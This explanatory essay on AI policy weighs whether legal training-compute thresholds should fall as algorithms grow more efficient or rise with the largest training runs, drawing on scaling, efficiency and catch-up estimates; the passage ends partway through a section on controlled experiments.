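# Whether AI compute thresholds should fall with efficiency or rise with the frontier

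## What a training-compute threshold does and why its level is disputed

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law's requirements apply to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and SB 53, California's law on the largest AI developers, sets one at 10^26. Depending on the law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, secure it against theft or report serious incidents.

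Since legislators set these thresholds, developers have needed less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, while the largest training runs have tended to grow. Some people therefore want to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering models of the same ability as they require less computation to train. Others want to raise it, so that it keeps covering only the few companies with the largest runs.

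### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chip-weeks.

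For a standard language model a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the factor of 6. To process one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4 per parameter.

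For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10% below the European threshold of 10^25 and about an eleventh of the Californian threshold of 10^26. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would pass the European threshold. To pass the Californian one, its developer would need something like 340 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, Epoch AI counts only the parameters in use, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them on each token would also come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 15 trillion tokens.

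Outsiders often don't know a model's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on. They can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for large runs. If the model above took 10,000 A100 chips 83 days at 40% of peak speed, this method also gives 9 × 10^24. But someone who knows only the 30 to 50% range gets an estimate between 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, and cannot tell whether the model crossed the European line. Epoch AI's own estimates are less certain than this. It treats its best-documented figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31, which is more than the factor of 10 between the two legal lines.

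A training-compute total also depends on which computation is counted. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. The AI Act counts both, along with the generation of synthetic training data. Growth in post-training has since strengthened the case for the broader count. In a 2025 piece with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

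Even the broader count can leave out relevant compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains abilities that came from the larger one's training. DistilBERT, an early case that the same piece describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's own training run would include that 3% but not the compute used to train the teacher.

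### Why regulators use it anyway

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability at real tasks, which tends to bring greater risk. These links are loose. A small fall in loss can come with a sudden jump in some skill, and the harm a skill can do depends on who wants to misuse it and how well defended the targets are. For this reason Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

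A compute threshold can also be applied before training starts, because developers must reserve chips and money for a large run and so know roughly how much compute it will use. Regulators can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft. A capability test cannot trigger those duties at the start of training because there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can also partly check a developer's reported compute, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can confirm how much hardware a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. This check is weaker when the developer owns its data centres.

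Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A company can deliberately make a model do badly on a test, but with given methods it cannot cut training compute without making the model worse. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold tends to spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Their estimate assumes an optimistic price for rented chips and excludes staff and failed experiments.

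The Institute for Law & AI article calls the compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and nobody in this literature defends it as a measurement of danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence from October 2024, describes the usual two-stage scheme, in which developers test every model above the threshold and regulators restrict a model only based on the test results. Without the threshold, the piece argues, every startup would have to pay for expensive tests on models that are almost certainly not dangerous.

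If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and a regulator can then clear it, but a dangerous model below the threshold gets no further review, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. This is a reason to set the threshold low. However, each reduction brings in additional developers with less money and gives regulators more reports to read, nearly all of them about harmless models.

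### Why any number goes out of date

Even a well-chosen threshold will become outdated, because algorithmic efficiency improves, which reduces the training compute a given capability requires, and because training runs grow larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending.

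Chips also deliver more computation per dollar than they used to. This doesn't change how capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can be, but it means more developers can afford to train one.

Legislators can respond in three ways:

- A **fixed threshold** keeps the same number until someone amends it.
- A **falling threshold** comes down over time so that it keeps matching the same level of capability.
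- A **rising threshold** goes up over time so that it keeps covering only the leading models, usually by reference to the largest training run.

A formula in the law can move the threshold, or a regulator can have the power to revise it. Heim and Koessler give two example formulas, one setting the threshold at the compute of the highest-compute model to date and the other at a tenth of that.

The choice soon makes a large difference. The table starts all three thresholds at 10^25 FLOP and assumes the largest training run also uses 10^25. It then lowers one threshold at the rate Ho and colleagues found and raises another at the rate Epoch AI gives. The figures extend past average rates and are not a forecast.

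| Years elapsed | Fixed | Falling | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^26 |

After three years, the falling and rising lines differ by a factor of about 1,900. The model from the worked example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, starts just below all the lines. A year later, another developer could match its abilities with about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still just below the falling line, because a falling threshold is meant to track a constant level of ability. Under the rising line, a developer could by then train a model with nearly five times the original compute, and with better methods, without facing any obligations.

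### Two aims and two frontiers

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on which of two aims takes priority. One is to catch a dangerous capability wherever it appears. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it matters little whether its developer is rich or whether larger models exist. The other aim is to limit the duties to the developers best able to bear them, a group small enough for a regulator to supervise properly.

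A single threshold could serve both aims while the most capable models were also the largest training runs of a few firms, which was a fair description in 2024. Transformer wrote that year that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and it favored a threshold that rose slowly as each generation proved safe. Its closing note said that better algorithms would probably give smaller models dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but left the question open. An older forecast by CNAS, a Washington think tank, was that rising costs might leave the most advanced training to an oligopoly, while the cost of training a model to any given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

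On this view, a threshold that rises with the frontier is still useful because it covers each new capability when it first appears, in the largest models. Coverage ends later, as the capability spreads to models below the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the capability is and how well society has prepared for it. According to Epoch AI, a law built on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold.

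The case for raising the threshold as the frontier advances is weaker if new capabilities first appear in models other than those trained with the most compute. The word "frontier" tends to hide this possibility because it can mean either the most capable models at a given date or the models that took the most compute to train. Heim and Koessler could use the word for both in 2024, when they placed models "at the frontier" between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The AI Act links the two senses in law, because it is concerned with models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

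Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that regulation based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold can therefore miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

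Post-training is part of the explanation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation set-ups differed, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but pre-training alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead.

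backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the disclosed figure includes post-training, so the models are not below 10^26 merely because Anthropic left something out of the count. But the disclosure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the thread, points out that it is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line. If they are, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the company's strongest models but misses the tier beneath them, which includes models that advanced the frontier of capability in 2026.

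## The reasoning for lowering the line and for raising it

Heim and Koessler give a reason to lower a compute threshold and a reason to raise it, and both start from better training methods. Lowering the threshold at the pace of efficiency gains keeps it tied to one level of capability. The reason to raise it is that the same gains let more developers reach that level, including startups and university groups for whom the duties are a heavier burden, and the regulator then has more developers to supervise.

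Cheaper chips also bring more developers over the threshold. Raising the threshold for that reason means less work for regulators and developers but, as Heim and Koessler point out, it also means accepting more risk.

Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. If society gets better at withstanding attacks, a model of a given ability does less harm than it would have a year earlier, so the threshold can fall more slowly, stay put or rise. The upper limit assumes that society does not become more vulnerable. They acknowledge that malicious actors may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, in which case a threshold meant to hold risk constant would have to fall faster than methods improve.

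They also expect the thresholds to rise for a reason unrelated to efficiency. Regulators set the current levels out of caution, without knowing whether models of that size were dangerous, and can raise them if tests show that the models are harmless. That would justify an increase when the evidence arrives, but not one every year.

The problem is worse where crossing the threshold triggers an expensive process. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a US agency approve each frontier model before training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. It calls the number of firms a "shallow" challenge, since few can afford the largest runs, but calls what it terms compute threshold decay a "deep" one. Under a fixed threshold, better methods let dangerous models escape certification, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computation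 brings more firms over it, which is a reason to raise it.

*Certified Safe* uses projections from CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) to show how quickly the cost of training a model with given capabilities falls. Training a model with the capabilities that 10^26 FLOP could produce in 2024 would have cost over $150 million that year, but would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. *Certified Safe* infers that an agency with a fixed threshold would end up regulating anyone who owned a few $30,000 chips.

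This inference is mistaken. The projected costs are for reaching a given capability, and they fall so fast because better methods reduce the compute required. The cost of performing 10^26 operations falls only as chip performance per dollar improves, which *Certified Safe* itself says doubles about every two years. At that rate, a run at the threshold would cost about $37 million in 2028. A falling threshold would eventually cover people who own only a few chips. Under a fixed one, the regulator's caseload would also grow, but much more slowly than these figures suggest.

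### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model who benefits from these improvements, and when. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and training methods determine how much performance comes out of those operations:

b = f_h(i)

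p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here b is the compute budget and p is performance, meaning only a technical score such as loss. Both functions improve over time, so the same spending yields more performance each year.

Each year's efficiency improvements lower the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can reach it. This is the access effect. The same improvements also let a given budget buy more performance, including for the developers with the largest budgets, which is the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. By then, a student could afford to match the 2017 result, and someone with $1,000 could train a better classifier.

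The model has three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. A dangerous "Capability X" appears once an AI model passes a certain level of performance. At first, none of the three can reach that level. The large investor can reach it after one round of improvements, the company after another, and eventually the individual. By the time the company has X, the large investor may have reached a more dangerous capability, Y. Large developers tend to find dangers first because they have more money and so always get higher performance from the same methods.

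The time X takes to spread depends on the gap between developers' budgets. Suppose for simplicity that better methods multiply the value of everyone's compute by g each year, leaving chip prices aside. A developer with one hundredth of the leader's budget then reaches X ln(100)/ln(g) years after the leader. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, which would put the delay between 4.2 years (g = 3) and 1.1 years (g = 60).

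Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. In their basic model, budgets stay constant, every developer gets the same improvements, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leading companies increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which lengthens the period. If a leader publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, the period ends at once. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, developers of cheaper open-weight models have often caught up in less than a year.

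The model supports a rising threshold fairly directly. If the largest developers meet each new danger first, a regulator who watches only them still gets the earliest warning, and society can use the critical period to prepare. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, say that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". This oversight is only sufficient temporarily because the access effect brings X to smaller developers even if the leader never releases its model. Anyone who worries about X regardless of who holds it therefore has a reason to lower the threshold as X becomes cheaper to develop.

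The leading companies find dangers first, which is a reason to keep them covered, but a falling threshold and a rising one both do that as long as these companies also have the largest training runs. Supporters of a rising threshold therefore also need a reason to exempt smaller developers. They might argue that a regulator with hundreds of small developers to supervise will supervise the leading companies less carefully, or that the duties burden small developers more than the safety benefits justify.

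It is also uncertain how long the leaders will stay ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually wipe out most of their advantage. In the scaling law it uses, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss that training can still remove by only about 30%. The paper compares a developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000, assuming both get the same improvements in chips and methods. The gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years, then narrows as both approach the same floor. With an older scaling law, the gap starts to narrow after about ten years.

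If this is right, the advantage that leaders can use in defence shrinks over time. But the calculation is about predicting human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it carries over to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Their comparison of real models by parameter count was also inconclusive.

### The two rules as formulas

Let T0 be the threshold at the start and t the number of years since. If methods become g times more efficient each year and the largest training run grows by a factor of s, the two rules are:

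falling: T(t) = T0 / g^t

rising: T(t) = T0 × s^t

The falling threshold is constant in effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains since year 0. A model trained with C operations in year t has an effective compute of C × g^t, and it is above the falling threshold exactly when this exceeds T0. The rising threshold instead stays at a constant share of the compute used in the largest training run.

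As an illustration, suppose the thresholds and the largest run all start at 10^26 FLOP, methods become 3 times more efficient each year, and the largest run grows 4-fold. These are round numbers chosen for the example. After three years the position is:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effective compute at the threshold, relative to the start | Threshold as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
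| Falling | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 | 1/1,728 |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 27 | 1/64 |
| Rising | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1,728 | 1 |

The two moving thresholds are now about 1,700 times apart. This gap, (g × s)^3, equals the growth in the largest run's effective compute, so the choice of rule matters more the faster the largest developers advance. CNAS projected in 2024 that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest runs could use about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute and about a million times its effective compute. If so, the two thresholds would be about a million times apart.

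The effect of the fixed threshold changes over time. After three years, a model needs 27 times the original effective compute to cross it, so more capable models can stay below it. The threshold has also fallen to 1/64 of the compute used in the largest training run, so it can cover many developers far behind the leader. It would satisfy neither someone who wants to hold capability constant nor someone who wants to regulate only the leading companies.

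In year three, all models trained with more than 3.7 × 10^24 and less than 6.4 × 10^27 operations fall between the two moving thresholds. At the price per operation that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, runs at the two ends would cost about $2.6 million and $4.5 billion, and less if chips became cheaper. A well-funded startup, a university consortium or a government laboratory could pay for a run at the low end. The high end would include every large AI company except the one with the biggest run. It would also include many of the smaller models that the leader trains alongside its largest.

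There would be plenty of hardware for such runs outside the best-known laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, although they may hold a much larger share within a few years. It is unclear how much of the rest would go into training general-purpose models.

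A less strict rising rule would narrow the gap. A threshold kept at a tenth of the largest run would be 6.4 × 10^26 in year three and would cover the leader's closest competitors, but it would still be about 170 times the falling threshold.

### Absolute and relative danger

Much of the disagreement is about whether a capability remains dangerous once better models exist. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the pathogen is just as deadly after another company trains a stronger model. But a model that finds security holes in software is often less useful to an attacker once defenders have checked the same code with a better model.

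Fogelson and colleagues put a similar distinction in mathematical terms. Like Gundlach and colleagues, with whom they share several authors, they compare a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one whose budget is constant, but they ask the question for any measure of performance that never falls as compute increases. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers shrinks to nothing in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This second result assumes that growth is reasonably smooth.)

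Chess illustrates the reasoning for both raising and lowering the line. Engines may keep improving for a very long time, so a developer with more compute can keep beating one with less. But any cheap smartphone can already beat the human world champion, so more compute gives no advantage to someone who only needs to beat people.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this to misuse. Once a model can reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability or guide a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Followers will eventually reach that level, whatever the leaders have achieved by then. But the number of targets an attacker can strike, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender have no obvious limit, so a leader may stay ahead on these indefinitely.

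A threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient suits dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, because reaching that level takes less compute over time. Where attackers and defenders compete, it makes more sense to tie the threshold to the most capable models, since a model far behind them may pose little threat. A single threshold has to cover both kinds of danger, and both occur even within cybersecurity.

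Relative danger also supports a rising threshold less than it seems to. A hospital's protection from an attack depends on the software it runs. The leading company may have a model that could find every flaw in that software, but until someone uses it and installs the repairs, an attacker with a much weaker model can still get in. The danger therefore depends on how the attacker's model compares with the defences in place, which may be years behind the best available.

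### Whether defence improves in time

Heim and Koessler's point about resilience suggests a test for the rising rule. Suppose that each year society becomes able to withstand models with d times as much effective compute at no greater risk. The threshold that keeps risk constant is then:

T(t) = T0 × (d/g)^t

If defences do not improve, d is 1 and the result is the falling rule. If they improve as fast as training methods, d equals g and the threshold should stay where it is. For the rising rule to keep risk constant, d must equal g × s, which is 12 in the example. Society would have to be able to tolerate a twelvefold increase every year in the effective compute of models below the threshold. That is a lot to expect, and d surely varies between dangers. Supporters of a rising threshold would do better to say that they accept some added risk because supervision is limited and costly.

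Governments can act during the critical period. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers of leading models use them to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They also propose controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders to limit biological misuse, since someone who can't make a pathogen can't do harm with its design. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put such measures at the centre of policy. They argue that controlling which systems people develop and how these spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want governments to also reduce the harm that a given amount of diffusion causes.

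Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that making good use of an "adaptation buffer" is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading. The summary of *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes this buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. The buffer does little good unless someone outside the company learns that it has begun. Through duties to test and report, the government learns when to start preparing, which is perhaps the best argument for a threshold that follows the leading models.

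Preparation may still not happen. Pilz and colleagues note that large developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that these tools may need access to sensitive networks or, to counter AI-driven manipulation, private messages. There may also be too little time. A company can fix a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, but followers have often caught up in a year or less, and a law on DNA screening could take longer than that.

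A better model may not help against some dangers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also consider models that nobody can control. A careful leading developer might recognise the problem and not deploy such a model, but efficiency gains would let more and more developers build one, until somebody less careful did. Heim and Koessler likewise say that a threshold below the leading models could be warranted if society does not adapt fast enough.

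### Whether the largest run is the most capable model

In the simple version of Pilz and colleagues' model, every developer has the same methods, so the largest training run always produces the most capable AI model. If methods differ, a smaller run can produce a more capable AI model than a larger one.

In the third year of the example, the largest run uses 6.4 × 10^27 operations. A competitor trains with half as much compute but is one year ahead in methods, which at the assumed rate makes each operation three times as effective. Its effective compute is therefore 1.5 times that of the largest run, and its model is probably more capable. Yet the competitor has no duties under the rising threshold, because it used only half the compute needed to reach it. The falling threshold would cover the competitor, whose run is over 800 times that limit. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026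 models needed less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this problem is not just theoretical.

A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the compute used by the most capable model. The threshold would then drop whenever a model that used less compute took the lead, and the regulator would need to agree with the companies on which model was most capable.

A compute threshold for general-purpose models is the wrong instrument for specialised ones, whether it falls or rises. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools could help develop biological weapons. If efficiency tripled every year, a falling threshold that started at 10^26 operations would take more than twelve years to reach 10^20.

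Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can greatly change a model's risk without adding any training compute. This complicates the falling rule in particular, because a threshold that follows only training efficiency could stay too high.

### The hardest objection to each rule

Lowering the threshold works only up to a point. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, considers a plan that would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. The plan works only if training a dangerous model requires a large cluster and models below the threshold are harmless. As methods improve, a government can lower the threshold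 so that models below it remain harmless, but at some point developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, Barnett writes, compute-based governance would probably be infeasible.

An A100 chip running at full speed performs about 10^22 operations in a year. A threshold that starts at 10^26 operations and falls 3-fold a year would reach that level in about eight years. If it fell 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, it would get there in a little over two. Barnett therefore expects that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also need to restrict some research into better methods, a far more intrusive policy than a reporting requirement.

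The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also discusses how hard it is to stop diffusion. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. AI chips can be a similar bottleneck only while dangerous models need a lot of them.

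Open-weight models are a further problem for the falling rule. Once anyone can download a model with a given dangerous capability, there is little to gain from making the next developer to reach it test for it and guard the weights. A regulator would do better to stop lowering the threshold at that point. But this argument doesn't apply while only a few companies have the capability, and Barnett judges that releasing a model is almost impossible to reverse. So the falling threshold is most useful in the years between a capability's discovery and its first open release.

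During those same years, a rising threshold stops covering the capability. In the example, the first developer to train with more than 10^26 operations has to meet all the duties. Three years later, another developer can build an equally capable model with 3.7 × 10^24 operations and has no duty even to check what it can do. The first developer's tests showed the regulator that the capability was possible, but they don't show who has it now or whether the newcomer has put any safeguards on it. The newcomer may well have less money and experience to devote to safety.

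A supporter of the rising rule can answer that by then other protections should have taken over, such as DNA screening or better-defended networks. That is reasonable where such protections exist, but the formula raises the threshold every year even where they don't. Where individuals could cause great harm and no defence is in sight, Pilz and colleagues doubt that overseeing large compute users will be enough, and suggest governments may need to prepare moratoria on specific areas of research.

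## Measurements of how fast capabilities get cheaper to train

Lowering a threshold in step with efficiency requires an estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability shrinks. Published estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year, and thresholds set at the two ends would differ by a factor of about a thousand within two years. The estimates vary partly because limited data make them noisy and partly because researchers have measured different things. Some track the leading models, others track how quickly later models match them, and a few have trained small models with old and new methods to isolate the effect of the methods.

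### Trends in published models

The oldest estimates come from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, networks needed 44 times less, or about 1.7 times less each year. But this rate depends on using AlexNet as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the estimated rate could differ about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Early networks could reach an easy target with only a bit more compute than later ones, so later methods seem to have saved little. A falling threshold has the same problem, since the right rate for a modest capability may be wrong for an advanced one.

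The usual reference for language models is a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. Policy documents still rely on this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3-fold. The data cover only pre-training and stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

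There is also a problem of attribution. Later models had better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell from their results which of the two did the work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them. They first needed a measure of capability that covered old and new models alike, because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted

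score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama, each with four models that shared methods and data but differed in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. So the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

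The least certain input is k, which is estimated from twelve models. Using the Llama 2 models gives a yearly fall of 4-fold, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. The second figure is higher because extra compute appears to improve the Llama 3.1 models less, so better methods have to explain more of the progress. Including statistical error widens the range to 1- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

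Other evidence points to the low end. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, after adjusting for cheaper chips, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, fell 3.2-fold per year. But a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that collects such figures, quotes a 2025 guess of about 4-fold per year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

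### How quickly followers catch up

If a threshold is meant to catch a capability wherever it appears, the relevant measure is how fast the least training compute used to reach that capability falls, rather than how fast the leading models progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Barnett works, estimates this rate for 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60×. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

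Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored better. A tenfold saving in that time is about 40-fold a year. But the newer model, though smaller, costs more to run because it reasons at length before answering, which offsets some of the saving in training. The higher running cost may do little to limit misuse, since the absolute sums are small. In one study the post cites, working software exploits cost about $24 each.

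The first objection to the 60-fold figure was that two wasteful models produced it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model is the first to reach some score, the next efficient developer to match it seems to have made a huge advance. Grok 3 started one of the trend lines. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, according to outside estimates, and a week of progress in training methods can't explain that large a difference.

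The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic conceded the point. However, the rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is fragile. Developers of recent models have also had more opportunity to train for the benchmarks in the index. Even so, the critic thought 3-fold was too low, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the year to September 2026 for a model at one high score. Ho and colleagues made a similar direct comparison in an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper and found a median of 10-fold and a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. They considered it quite unreliable.

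*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* also finds the largest reductions in training compute among followers. Over its sample period, improvements shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of only 7.5, but the compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Part of the difference is that some developers train models much more efficiently than others. The paper finds that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another for the same result, a gap equal to more than three years of progress if efficiency triples each year. The paper excludes reasoning models.

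On this evidence, a catch-up rate of 10- to 20-fold a year seems more likely than 3-fold, though not with much confidence. Putting that number straight into a formula would still be a mistake, because much of the measured fall happens once, when an efficient developer matches an inefficient pioneer. If a regulator bases the starting threshold on the most efficient model known to have a capability, the threshold already reflects that one-time fall and should then come down more slowly.

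### Old and new methods side by side

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but they have to use small models. A researcher can train one model with an old method and another with a new one, keep everything else equal, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests at the University of Chicago on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size together made training about 3.5 times more efficient. The transformer, the network design language models have used since 2017, improved efficiency by 10 to 50 times or more, but only in large training runs.

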